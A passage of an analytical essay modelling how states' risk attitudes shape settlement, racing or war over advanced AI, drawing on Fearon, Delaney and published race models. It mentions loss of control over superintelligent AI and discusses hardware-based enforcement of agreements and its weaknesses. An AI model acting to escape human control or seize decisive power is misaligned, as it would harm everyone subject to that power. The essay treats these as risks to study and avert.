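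Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* also argues from diminishing returns. When two sides divide a fixed amount, either can gain only at the other's expense, but Drexler considers what happens if AI makes the total a thousand times larger. If each side starts with half and values every doubling of its resources equally, keeping half of the larger total gives it about 10 doublings, and taking 90 percent gives it about 10.8. The extra share adds less than a tenth to its gain, which is a poor reason to risk a conflict that could destroy everything.

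Drexler concedes that real preferences are not quite logarithmic. With a logarithm, moving from $100 million to $200 million a year is worth as much as moving from $100,000 to $200,000, but most people would care much more about the second change. This helps the argument, because it means utility flattens faster than a logarithm once people are rich. A second qualification weakens the argument, which requires governments to face one large decision about the whole expansion. If they bargain over each small increase as it arrives, the gains from greed are again large relative to what is at stake.

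Diminishing returns are also less plausible for status and power. Drexler notes that people can care about their rank, and calls the value that some place on power over others "problematic". Two governments can both become a thousand times richer, but they cannot each be more powerful than the other. A government might therefore be risk-averse about wealth and risk-acceptant about control, so a settlement over wealth would not necessarily settle who has control.

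### A catastrophe that neither side escapes

Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could lead to defeat, war, or people losing control of superintelligent AI. Loss of control has the same effect as a cost of war in the bargaining model, because it lowers the value of the contest to both sides without changing the shape of their utility functions.

How much the risk of catastrophe discourages states from racing depends on how convex their utility is. Suppose that two states with equal chances can divide the stake evenly or race for all of it, and that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, the figure Roussel and colleagues use. If catastrophe is as bad as losing, each state's expected utility from racing is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. With utility of the form x^r, both prefer the even division unless r is above about 1.23. Two states with utility x² would prefer to race at any risk of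 catastrophe below 50 percent.

The deterrent is stronger if catastrophe is worse than defeat, a possibility Roussel and colleagues allow. If catastrophe is as far below defeat as defeat is below victory, a 15 percent risk lowers the value of the race to 0.275, and r must exceed about 1.86 before the states prefer to race. So a risk that both governments take seriously could outweigh a fair amount of convexity.

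Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers who have no concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That would make them less cautious, but also less afraid of a rival gaining a decisive advantage, and so less inclined to start a preventive war.

### Whether superintelligence would be decisive

The case for convexity is much weaker if nobody can gain a decisive advantage. Fearon himself, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, thinks that AGI is unlikely to let one state conquer another that has nuclear weapons. AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

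A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, against an enemy that uses decoys and keeps its command systems off the internet. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a state from smuggling in small nuclear devices or releasing underwater drones near a port. Fearon points to North Korea, whose population is about 2 percent of China's. Its weapons make it quite safe from invasion, however much richer its enemies become.

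If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI race keeps its independence. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that an America that came second could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but could not use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, because it would not risk its own cities for that.

Letting the loser keep part of what it would otherwise lose shrinks the prize, though it does not make anyone's utility less convex. A smaller prize matters because costs in the model are relative to the prize. Suppose a contest would cost each state 0.1 when the stake is dominance or subjugation. If the loser keeps half of what it would otherwise lose, the same contest costs 0.2 relative to what remains at stake. For two evenly matched states with utility x^r, that raises the level of r above which no settlement exists from 1.32 to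 1.74.

The shape of the curve might change too. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much stronger in some fields than in others. If so, a small lead would never suddenly turn into total control. A state with half the capability might get roughly half the benefits, and its utility over capability would be close to a straight line.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that even a perfect strategist cannot remove the risk from war. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have failed and left the attacking army surrounded. AGI might have found the best available plan, but that plan would still have been a gamble. Military victory also does not guarantee political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

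The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view in its title. Goldstein and Salib leave the question open, but warn that a state whose AI could disable every other arsenal could dictate terms to the world. Fearon allows that AGI could make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed, and that states would respond with a costly and possibly dangerous arms race. He expects the responses to work, but he is judging technology that does not exist yet.

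Leaders also act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, argues that expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how close it really is. A government that wrongly believes AGI would give a decisive advantage will value half the capability as little as it would if it were right. Fearon mentions attitudes to risk only in passing, writing that people have debated since the nuclear age began how much to fear "crazy or highly risk-acceptant nuclear-armed leaders". This is more cautious than his 1995 comparison of risk-acceptant leaders to compulsive gamblers.

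### What governments have said and done

American officials describe AI as a race. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had already called for a Manhattan Project-scale program to build AGI.

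Trump's slogan is a claim that, with this technology, only first place counts. A president who believed it would want to win whatever their attitude to risk. The slogan describes convexity that comes from a winner-take-all prize, and is not evidence of a taste for gambling.

Trump also says that the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead. A leading state should avoid gambles if its curve is S-shaped, as in the Roussel model. Cutting safety rules while in the lead therefore fits poorly with the idea that states take risks because they are falling behind. It would make sense for a government that doubts the dangers of AI, wants economic growth, or fears losing its lead, and any such government could be risk-averse.

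China's behaviour is harder to read. In August 2025 its State Council published the "AI Plus" plan, which concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Chinese companies may be more eager to pursue it. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

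Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, learn what they can through espionage, and then put the technology to better use. A risk-averse government might choose this course to avoid an expensive race, and a risk-neutral one might choose it if it doubted the value of being first. Even a risk-acceptant government might choose it if it expected a better chance to gamble later.

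Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. According to Roussel and colleagues, it raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI systems. The two countries' signatures show little about their preferences, because any government can say it fears a catastrophe, whatever its attitude to risk. The declaration also did not assure either country that its rival would hold back, which is what a cautious state would want most.

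A conditional offer of restraint would be somewhat more informative. If an American president accepted guardrails on AI, provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, this would suggest that a safe outcome near parity may be acceptable, which is some evidence against a strong taste for all-or-nothing bets. But the condition would only show that the president thinks being far behind is bad, as every government in the bargaining model does. To learn whether American preferences are convex, we would need to know how much better it is to be far ahead than to be level, which such an offer would not reveal. A president can also accept guardrails in an interview without accepting any particular treaty.

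A state's behaviour can also change because its beliefs change. Roussel and colleagues read the AI safety summits and new safety institutes of 2023 and 2024 as signs that governments were becoming more worried about losing control of AI. If that worry later faded in Washington, policy would become bolder even if nobody's attitude to risk had changed.

A government that refused an enforceable guarantee of parity would reveal more about its risk preferences, but only to someone who knew what odds it expected in a race. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. If they put their chance of winning at 80 percent and the cost of the contest at 0.1, the race is worth 0.7 to them, and they would refuse an even split even if they were risk-neutral. With Forethought's logarithmic utility, an even split would be worth 0.92 to them, and they would accept it. As in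 Dickinson's bargaining experiment, an observer who saw only the refusal could not tell whether it came from optimism about winning or from risk acceptance.

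## Settlement, race or war over advanced AI

In Fearon's model, states that cannot settle go to war. Rivals over advanced AI have a third option, because each can race to build the technology first. Such a race is a lottery, so a state's attitude to risk affects whether it prefers racing to a settlement.

### An example with three choices

Suppose that two equally strong rivals face three possible outcomes:

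- They split the benefits of AI evenly, and both keep to the agreement.
- They race peacefully, with an even chance each of winning everything. With probability q, the race instead ends in a catastrophe that is as bad for both as defeat.
- They go to war at even odds, which costs each side 0.2. The winner then develops AI safely, because it has no rival left to beat.

The race is worth (1 − q)/2 to each side, and war is worth 0.3. As before, a state's attitude to risk changes only the value of the split:

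| Utility of share x | Value of the split | The race beats the split when q is below | Does war beat the split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.71 | never | no |
| x | 0.50 | never | no |
| x^1.2 | 0.44 | 13% | no |
| x^1.5 | 0.35 | 29% | no |
| x² | 0.25 | 50% | yes |

A risk-neutral state prefers the split to a race that carries any risk of catastrophe, and a risk-averse state prefers it even to a perfectly safe race.

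Two states with utility x² prefer racing to war when q is below 40 percent, and they prefer war to the split at any q. If they became convinced that AI was dangerous enough to put q above 40 percent, they would stop racing and fight. They would accept the split only if war cost each of them more than 0.25 and q was above 50 percent. At the same cost of war but a lower q, they would race.

States with r between 1 and about 1.74 would always accept an even split rather than fight, but they would race if the risk was low enough. Racing therefore takes less convexity in a state's preferences than war does. This range of r is wider for nuclear powers, since a war between them would probably cost far more than 0.2.

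Fixed odds are also a poor model of a nuclear confrontation. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, won by the side willing to run the higher risk of escalation. So a risk-acceptant state might expect better than even odds against a cautious rival of equal strength.

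If catastrophe is instead worth −1, as far below defeat as defeat is below victory, the race is worth 0.5 − 1.5q. States with utility x² then prefer the race to the split only if q is below about 17 percent, and to war only if q is below about 13 percent.

### What published models assume about utility

Most formal models of AI races do not include a lasting split. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, leave it out on purpose. They argue that a powerful new technology could shift power so suddenly that it makes little sense to think of states bargaining over shares of a pie. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also have no division of the prize. The table shows what these and three other models assume:

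| Model | Winning | Losing | Catastrophe | If both states hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | 1 | 1 minus the enmity between the states | 0 | A safe race |
| Roussel and colleagues | 1 | 1 minus the winner's advantage | −C, where C can exceed 1 | A slower, safe race |
| Abraham and colleagues | A | B | Both states lose c | A slower, safer race |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | Racing alone is worth 2 | As bad as extinction | Worst case | Worth 10 |
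| *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | Worth 1 |

In the first three models, one state eventually wins even if both are careful. A state therefore chooses between two lotteries for the same prize, so the shape of its utility over shares of that prize has no effect. These models can show how much danger states will accept in order to win, but not whether they would rather have shared the prize.

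The example above fixes the risk of catastrophe, but Emery-Xu and colleagues let the states choose it. Each state has a research capability and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is its capability minus s, so more safety slows it down. If a state wins, its technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

Suppose that any lead, however small, wins the race and that neither state knows its own capability. Each state then chooses a safety level of μ/(2η), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the spread of possible capabilities and η is enmity. If both are 1, each state chooses 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, neither state takes any risk. When enmity is 1, the race is worth only 0.25 to each state, and a state with utility x² values an even split at the same 0.25. Competition can therefore make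 a race so dangerous that even strongly risk-acceptant states gain nothing by racing instead of splitting evenly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. Letting the states see each other's capabilities leads them to compete less if they are far apart, but to cut corners to win if they are close. In the simulations in an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), openness made disaster more likely only if a performance lead of 0.1 gave a state more than about a 65 percent chance of winning.

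Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be for states to pause. In their model a state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, in return for better odds. Their formulas give these thresholds for C when the two states are level:

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | A state pauses if its rival pauses when C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races when C is above |
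|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If C is below both thresholds, the two states race. If C is between the thresholds, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to pause. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing, because the state behind has more to gain from cutting corners.

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result with fewer parameters. Suppose winning is worth 1 more than losing, and a careful state has a 30 percent chance of beating one that hurries. Hurrying then gains a state 0.2 on average if its rival is careful. If the shared loss from hurrying is below 0.2, each state hurries whatever the other does. If it is above 0.2, mutual caution and mutual haste are both stable.

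*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* appears to contradict these results, but it assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. In its model, the size of the catastrophe does not deter states once a race has started, because the same term appears in both players' payoffs and cancels out. In the example above, if a rival is already racing and catastrophe is worth −1, staying out is worth −q and joining is worth 0.5(1 − q) − q. Joining is better by 0.5(1 − q), however bad the catastrophe is. Roussel and colleagues assume that a second racer increases the danger, so in their model a sufficiently bad catastrophe makes a state pause even if its rival is racing. In both models, a mutual agreement is much easier to justify than holding back alone.

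### Models with a lasting settlement

*The Manhattan Trap* describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. The conclusion depends on mutual restraint being worth much more than racing alone. A government that wanted to dominate might value racing alone at more than 10, and it would then race whatever its rival did.

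The paper also gives an example of a state racing despite fearing extinction. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control. If it does not build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, and the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It therefore builds, because a 10 percent chance of disaster is better than a 20 percent chance. Its attitude to risk does not affect the decision, because there are only two outcomes, survival and disaster. An agreement that cut the chance of China building to 5 percent would reverse the decision.

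*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is the only one of these models that discusses how much states value a larger share. It considers an agreement that either side could secretly break. If U is the value of winning relative to keeping the agreement, w is the chance that the first side to break it wins the race, and q is the risk of catastrophe, the agreement is stable when

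U × (1 − q) × w < 1

The paper sets U at 1.5. According to the paper, U would be between 2 and 10 if states valued resources linearly, and close to 1 if they cared little about gaining more than they have. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the agreement survives unless the first side to break it has more than a 74 percent chance of winning.

If the agreement is an even split and utility is x^r, U equals 2^r. A value of 1.5 therefore corresponds to an r of about 0.58, which is risk-averse. Other curves give very different results:

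| Utility of share x | U | Agreement survives a 10% risk of catastrophe if w is below | Agreement is stable for any w if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 1.41 | 79% | 29% |
| x^0.58 (the paper's value) | 1.5 | 74% | 33% |
| x | 2 | 56% | 50% |
| x² | 4 | 28% | 75% |

(The paper gives the level in the last column as 1/U, but its own condition implies 1 − 1/U. The two are equal only when U is 2.)

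Good inspections would keep w close to 50 percent, because the other side would respond quickly to a violation. That is enough to sustain the agreement in the first three rows. Better verification would not help when both states have utility x², because both prefer an open race to the split and would break the agreement even if inspectors detected the violation at once.

The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares a state's gain from winning with its loss in a catastrophe, both measured from a world where nobody builds advanced AI. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a ratio the essay describes as conservative, a mutual pause is stable once the risk of catastrophe reaches 10 percent. But for a state with utility x² that has half the benefits under a pause, winning adds 0.75, while a catastrophe no worse than defeat subtracts 0.25. The risk would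 have to reach 75 percent for the pause to be stable, as in the table. The risk needed for a stable pause therefore depends on how much a government values parity.

### War to stop a rival from winning

States that dislike gambling could still go to war over AI. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Oscar Delaney argues that both of Fearon's main explanations apply. Private information is one problem, because satellites can show the size of a rival's data centres but not which algorithms run in them. The gap will grow if developers keep their best models to themselves. Delaney thinks the commitment problem is more serious:

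1. The first country to build superintelligence is, in Delaney's estimate, more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. No one can hold a country with such an advantage to its earlier treaties.
3. Its rivals know this beforehand, so they would have to stake their independence on its good will.
4. They may therefore prefer to attack before it succeeds.

On this account, countries would much prefer a rival's superintelligence to a nuclear war if the rival could guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave them alone.

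Under Powell's condition for war, risk-neutral, patient states fight when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the coming rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the stake that war destroys. Suppose two equal states know that one of them will build superintelligence first, and that this has a 50 percent chance of making it unbeatable. Its chance of winning a war will rise from 50 to 75 percent, so its rival attacks now if war would destroy less than a fifth of the stake. If superintelligence were certain to make it unbeatable, the rival would attack if war would destroy less than a third.

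A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, but a government might expect a smaller war. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that an adversary could hope a cyber or conventional attack on data centres and chip factories would stay limited. It also describes a dilemma for the leading state. If rivals can steal its research, it has no lead worth racing for, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack. Fearon's doubts about AGI apply to Δ, since a state that lost the race but kept a secure nuclear deterrent would lose much less power. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

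Delaney proposes more transparency and, above all, better ways to make commitments. Transparency might also alarm a state by showing it a rival's progress. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers what the United States could do by itself. Even without complete trust, other governments might refrain from a preventive war if they were more confident that the United States would not trample them.

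A peaceful race can turn into this kind of war as one side falls behind. In the three-choice example, war is worth 0.3 and the race is worth (1 − q) times the chance of winning. If q is 10 percent and a state still has even odds in a war, it will attack once its chance of winning the race drops below one third. This is true for every attitude to risk, because both options are all-or-nothing lotteries.

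Whether the two sides can settle at that point depends partly on their attitudes to risk. A risk-neutral laggard would accept 30 percent of the benefits instead of fighting, and the leader could easily give up that much. The laggard would still have to trust the leader to keep sharing the benefits after winning. But if both sides have utility x² and even odds in war, each wants 55 percent, as in the $100 game, so they cannot settle even if they trust each other completely.

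### Telling the two causes apart

A historian who saw only that two states had raced or fought over AI could not tell which cause was responsible. The two explanations make different predictions, though:

| | Fear of a shift in power | Risk acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a war | The side that expects to fall behind | Either side |
| When | Before the rival's breakthrough | At any time, most likely when the sides are evenly matched |
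| Response to an enforceable even split | Both accept | Both may refuse |
| If AI progress stalls | The reason for war disappears | The dispute continues |

The most useful evidence of whether a government is risk-acceptant would be its response to an offer of parity that its rival could not break. A risk-neutral state that feared domination would accept, because the offer would remove that danger. A refusal could reflect either risk acceptance or optimism about winning the race.

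A choice between two enforceable deals would avoid this ambiguity. Suppose a government had to choose between an even split and a fair coin toss for everything. Its opinion of its own chances in the race would be irrelevant, because the coin sets the odds. A risk-averse government would choose the split, and a risk-acceptant one would choose the toss. O'Neill's test with a car and a boat would work without any measure of AI's total benefits. The government could choose between a coin toss that decides whether it leads in both military and commercial AI or in neither, and a coin toss that decides which one of the two it leads in. A government that prefers the first toss is risk-acceptant.

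No government is likely to face such a choice, but negotiations could provide weaker evidence. A government that mainly feared domination would ask for inspections and a permanent limit on both sides. A risk-acceptant government would have more reason to ask for rules that made the race safer but left it possible to win. Internal records would help most, as they did for Germany in 1917, particularly if officials wrote down their estimated odds of winning and the settlement they would accept instead of racing.

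The two causes can also operate together. If a government feared that a rival was about to break away and also placed little value on parity, a guarantee would remove only one of its reasons to fight. Risk-taking also depends on whether a state is ahead or behind. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state behind is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a related result that a wider gap between the states makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high and less dangerous when it is low. A government's recklessness may therefore reflect how much it fears its rival.

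### A safer race

A careful race, like the mutual pause in the Roussel model, could suit risk-acceptant rivals better than a split. If both states take every precaution, q is zero and each still has an even chance of winning everything. Each state values this at 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the split and 0.3 for war. The race gives them much of what a costless lottery would, without anyone having to hold a draw.

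The same agreement could also hold if states were able to cheat. A state that broke it and raced with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would need more than a 56 percent chance of winning to gain from doing so. This is the same threshold as for a risk-neutral state considering an even split, but here it applies whatever the state's attitude to risk. Inspections that kept a cheater's chance of winning near 50 percent would be enough to deter cheating.

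However, the agreement does not address the end of the race. A side whose chance of winning the race fell below 30 percent would prefer war if it still had even odds of winning one. A safe race therefore removes the obstacle that convex preferences create but leaves Delaney's commitment problem.

### A draw for control of AI

The two states could instead draw lots for the right to build superintelligence. This would also be worth 0.5 to each, and neither would need to cut corners to win a race. As with other costless lotteries, however, the loser would still prefer fighting a war worth 0.3 to accepting nothing.

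AI changes this problem because, if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, the winner of the draw can enforce the result after building it. The draw would need another enforcer only for the months or years before the breakthrough, but the loser would have a strong reason to attack during that time.

The states could avoid a final loser by drawing lots repeatedly, for example for the lead on each generation of models. As with the annual coin toss for a fishing ground, each loser would have a reason to wait for the next draw. This would work only if no single generation were decisive, because the winner of a decisive generation would have no reason to hold another draw.

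### Shares in a joint project

A joint project in which each state owned half would be equivalent to an even split. Two states with utility x² would each value it at 0.25 and would rather fight or race. They could still prefer the project if cooperation made AI more valuable, for instance by combining both countries' chips and researchers. If the same utility function applied to larger stakes, the project would have to be worth about 10 percent more than the original stake for them to prefer it to war, and about 34 percent more for them to prefer it to a race with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.

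A project could also divide benefits unevenly by design. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes that the winner of a race share part of the prize, which gives each side less reason to hurry. Suppose the winner keeps 80 percent and the loser gets 20. For both risk-neutral states and states with utility x², the difference between winning and losing falls from 1 to 0.6. The value of a safe race stays the same for risk-neutral states, because their average share is still half. For states with utility x², it falls from 0.5 to 0.34, and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would lower it to 0.31, only just more than the value of war. Prize-sharing can make a race safer, but too much of it would push risk-acceptant rivals towards war.

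If governments are risk-acceptant about control and risk-averse about wealth, as earlier examples suggested, a project could leave each state in complete control of AI on its own territory and divide the income among the partners. A government that wants to control other countries would still reject this arrangement.

### Who could enforce a settlement

No world authority is strong enough to make the United States or China keep such an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes building enforcement into AI chips. A secure processor on each chip would either report what the chip was doing or block forbidden work. Two blocs that did not trust each other could each design one of a pair of processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed, so neither bloc would have to trust a neutral party. In principle, the same chips could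 enforce the result of a lottery by letting only the winner's data centres train the most powerful systems.

Testing a random sample of chips would make large-scale tampering risky. If inspectors examined one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. But the paper also describes other weaknesses. If chips only reported violations, each side could use large amounts of unrestricted computing power as soon as the agreement collapsed. If chips blocked violations, a state that found a way around the block could gain a large lead while its rival was still restricted. Older chips without the processor would also need separate controls.

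Chips also cannot stop the loser of a draw from attacking by other means, such as bombing the winner's data centres, and risk-acceptant states are the most likely to need a draw. The threat of retaliation might deter an obvious attack, but Kreps and colleagues note in their edited collection that sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations might remain secret. An enforceable draw would therefore need defences around the winner's facilities strong enough to lower the loser's chance of success well below the 50 percent it would have in war.

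Another contribution to that collection, by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, proposes a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Members would have commercial reasons to comply, such as access to markets. The cartel could help enforce a division of economic benefits, but losing market access is a weak threat to a government that expects to dominate the world.

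AI might eventually help enforce a settlement. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could monitor arms agreements and might allow states to make binding commitments. Delaney suggests AI-based lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, and superintelligence that refuses to help its own country disempower others. A rival would have to verify that the system would refuse before it became powerful enough to make verification pointless. Fearon raises the related problem that no accountability mechanism would be secure enough for people to trust anyone, even their own government, with almost unlimited power gained through AI. The same problem applies to a joint project, whose member states would need some way to stop its managers from taking control.
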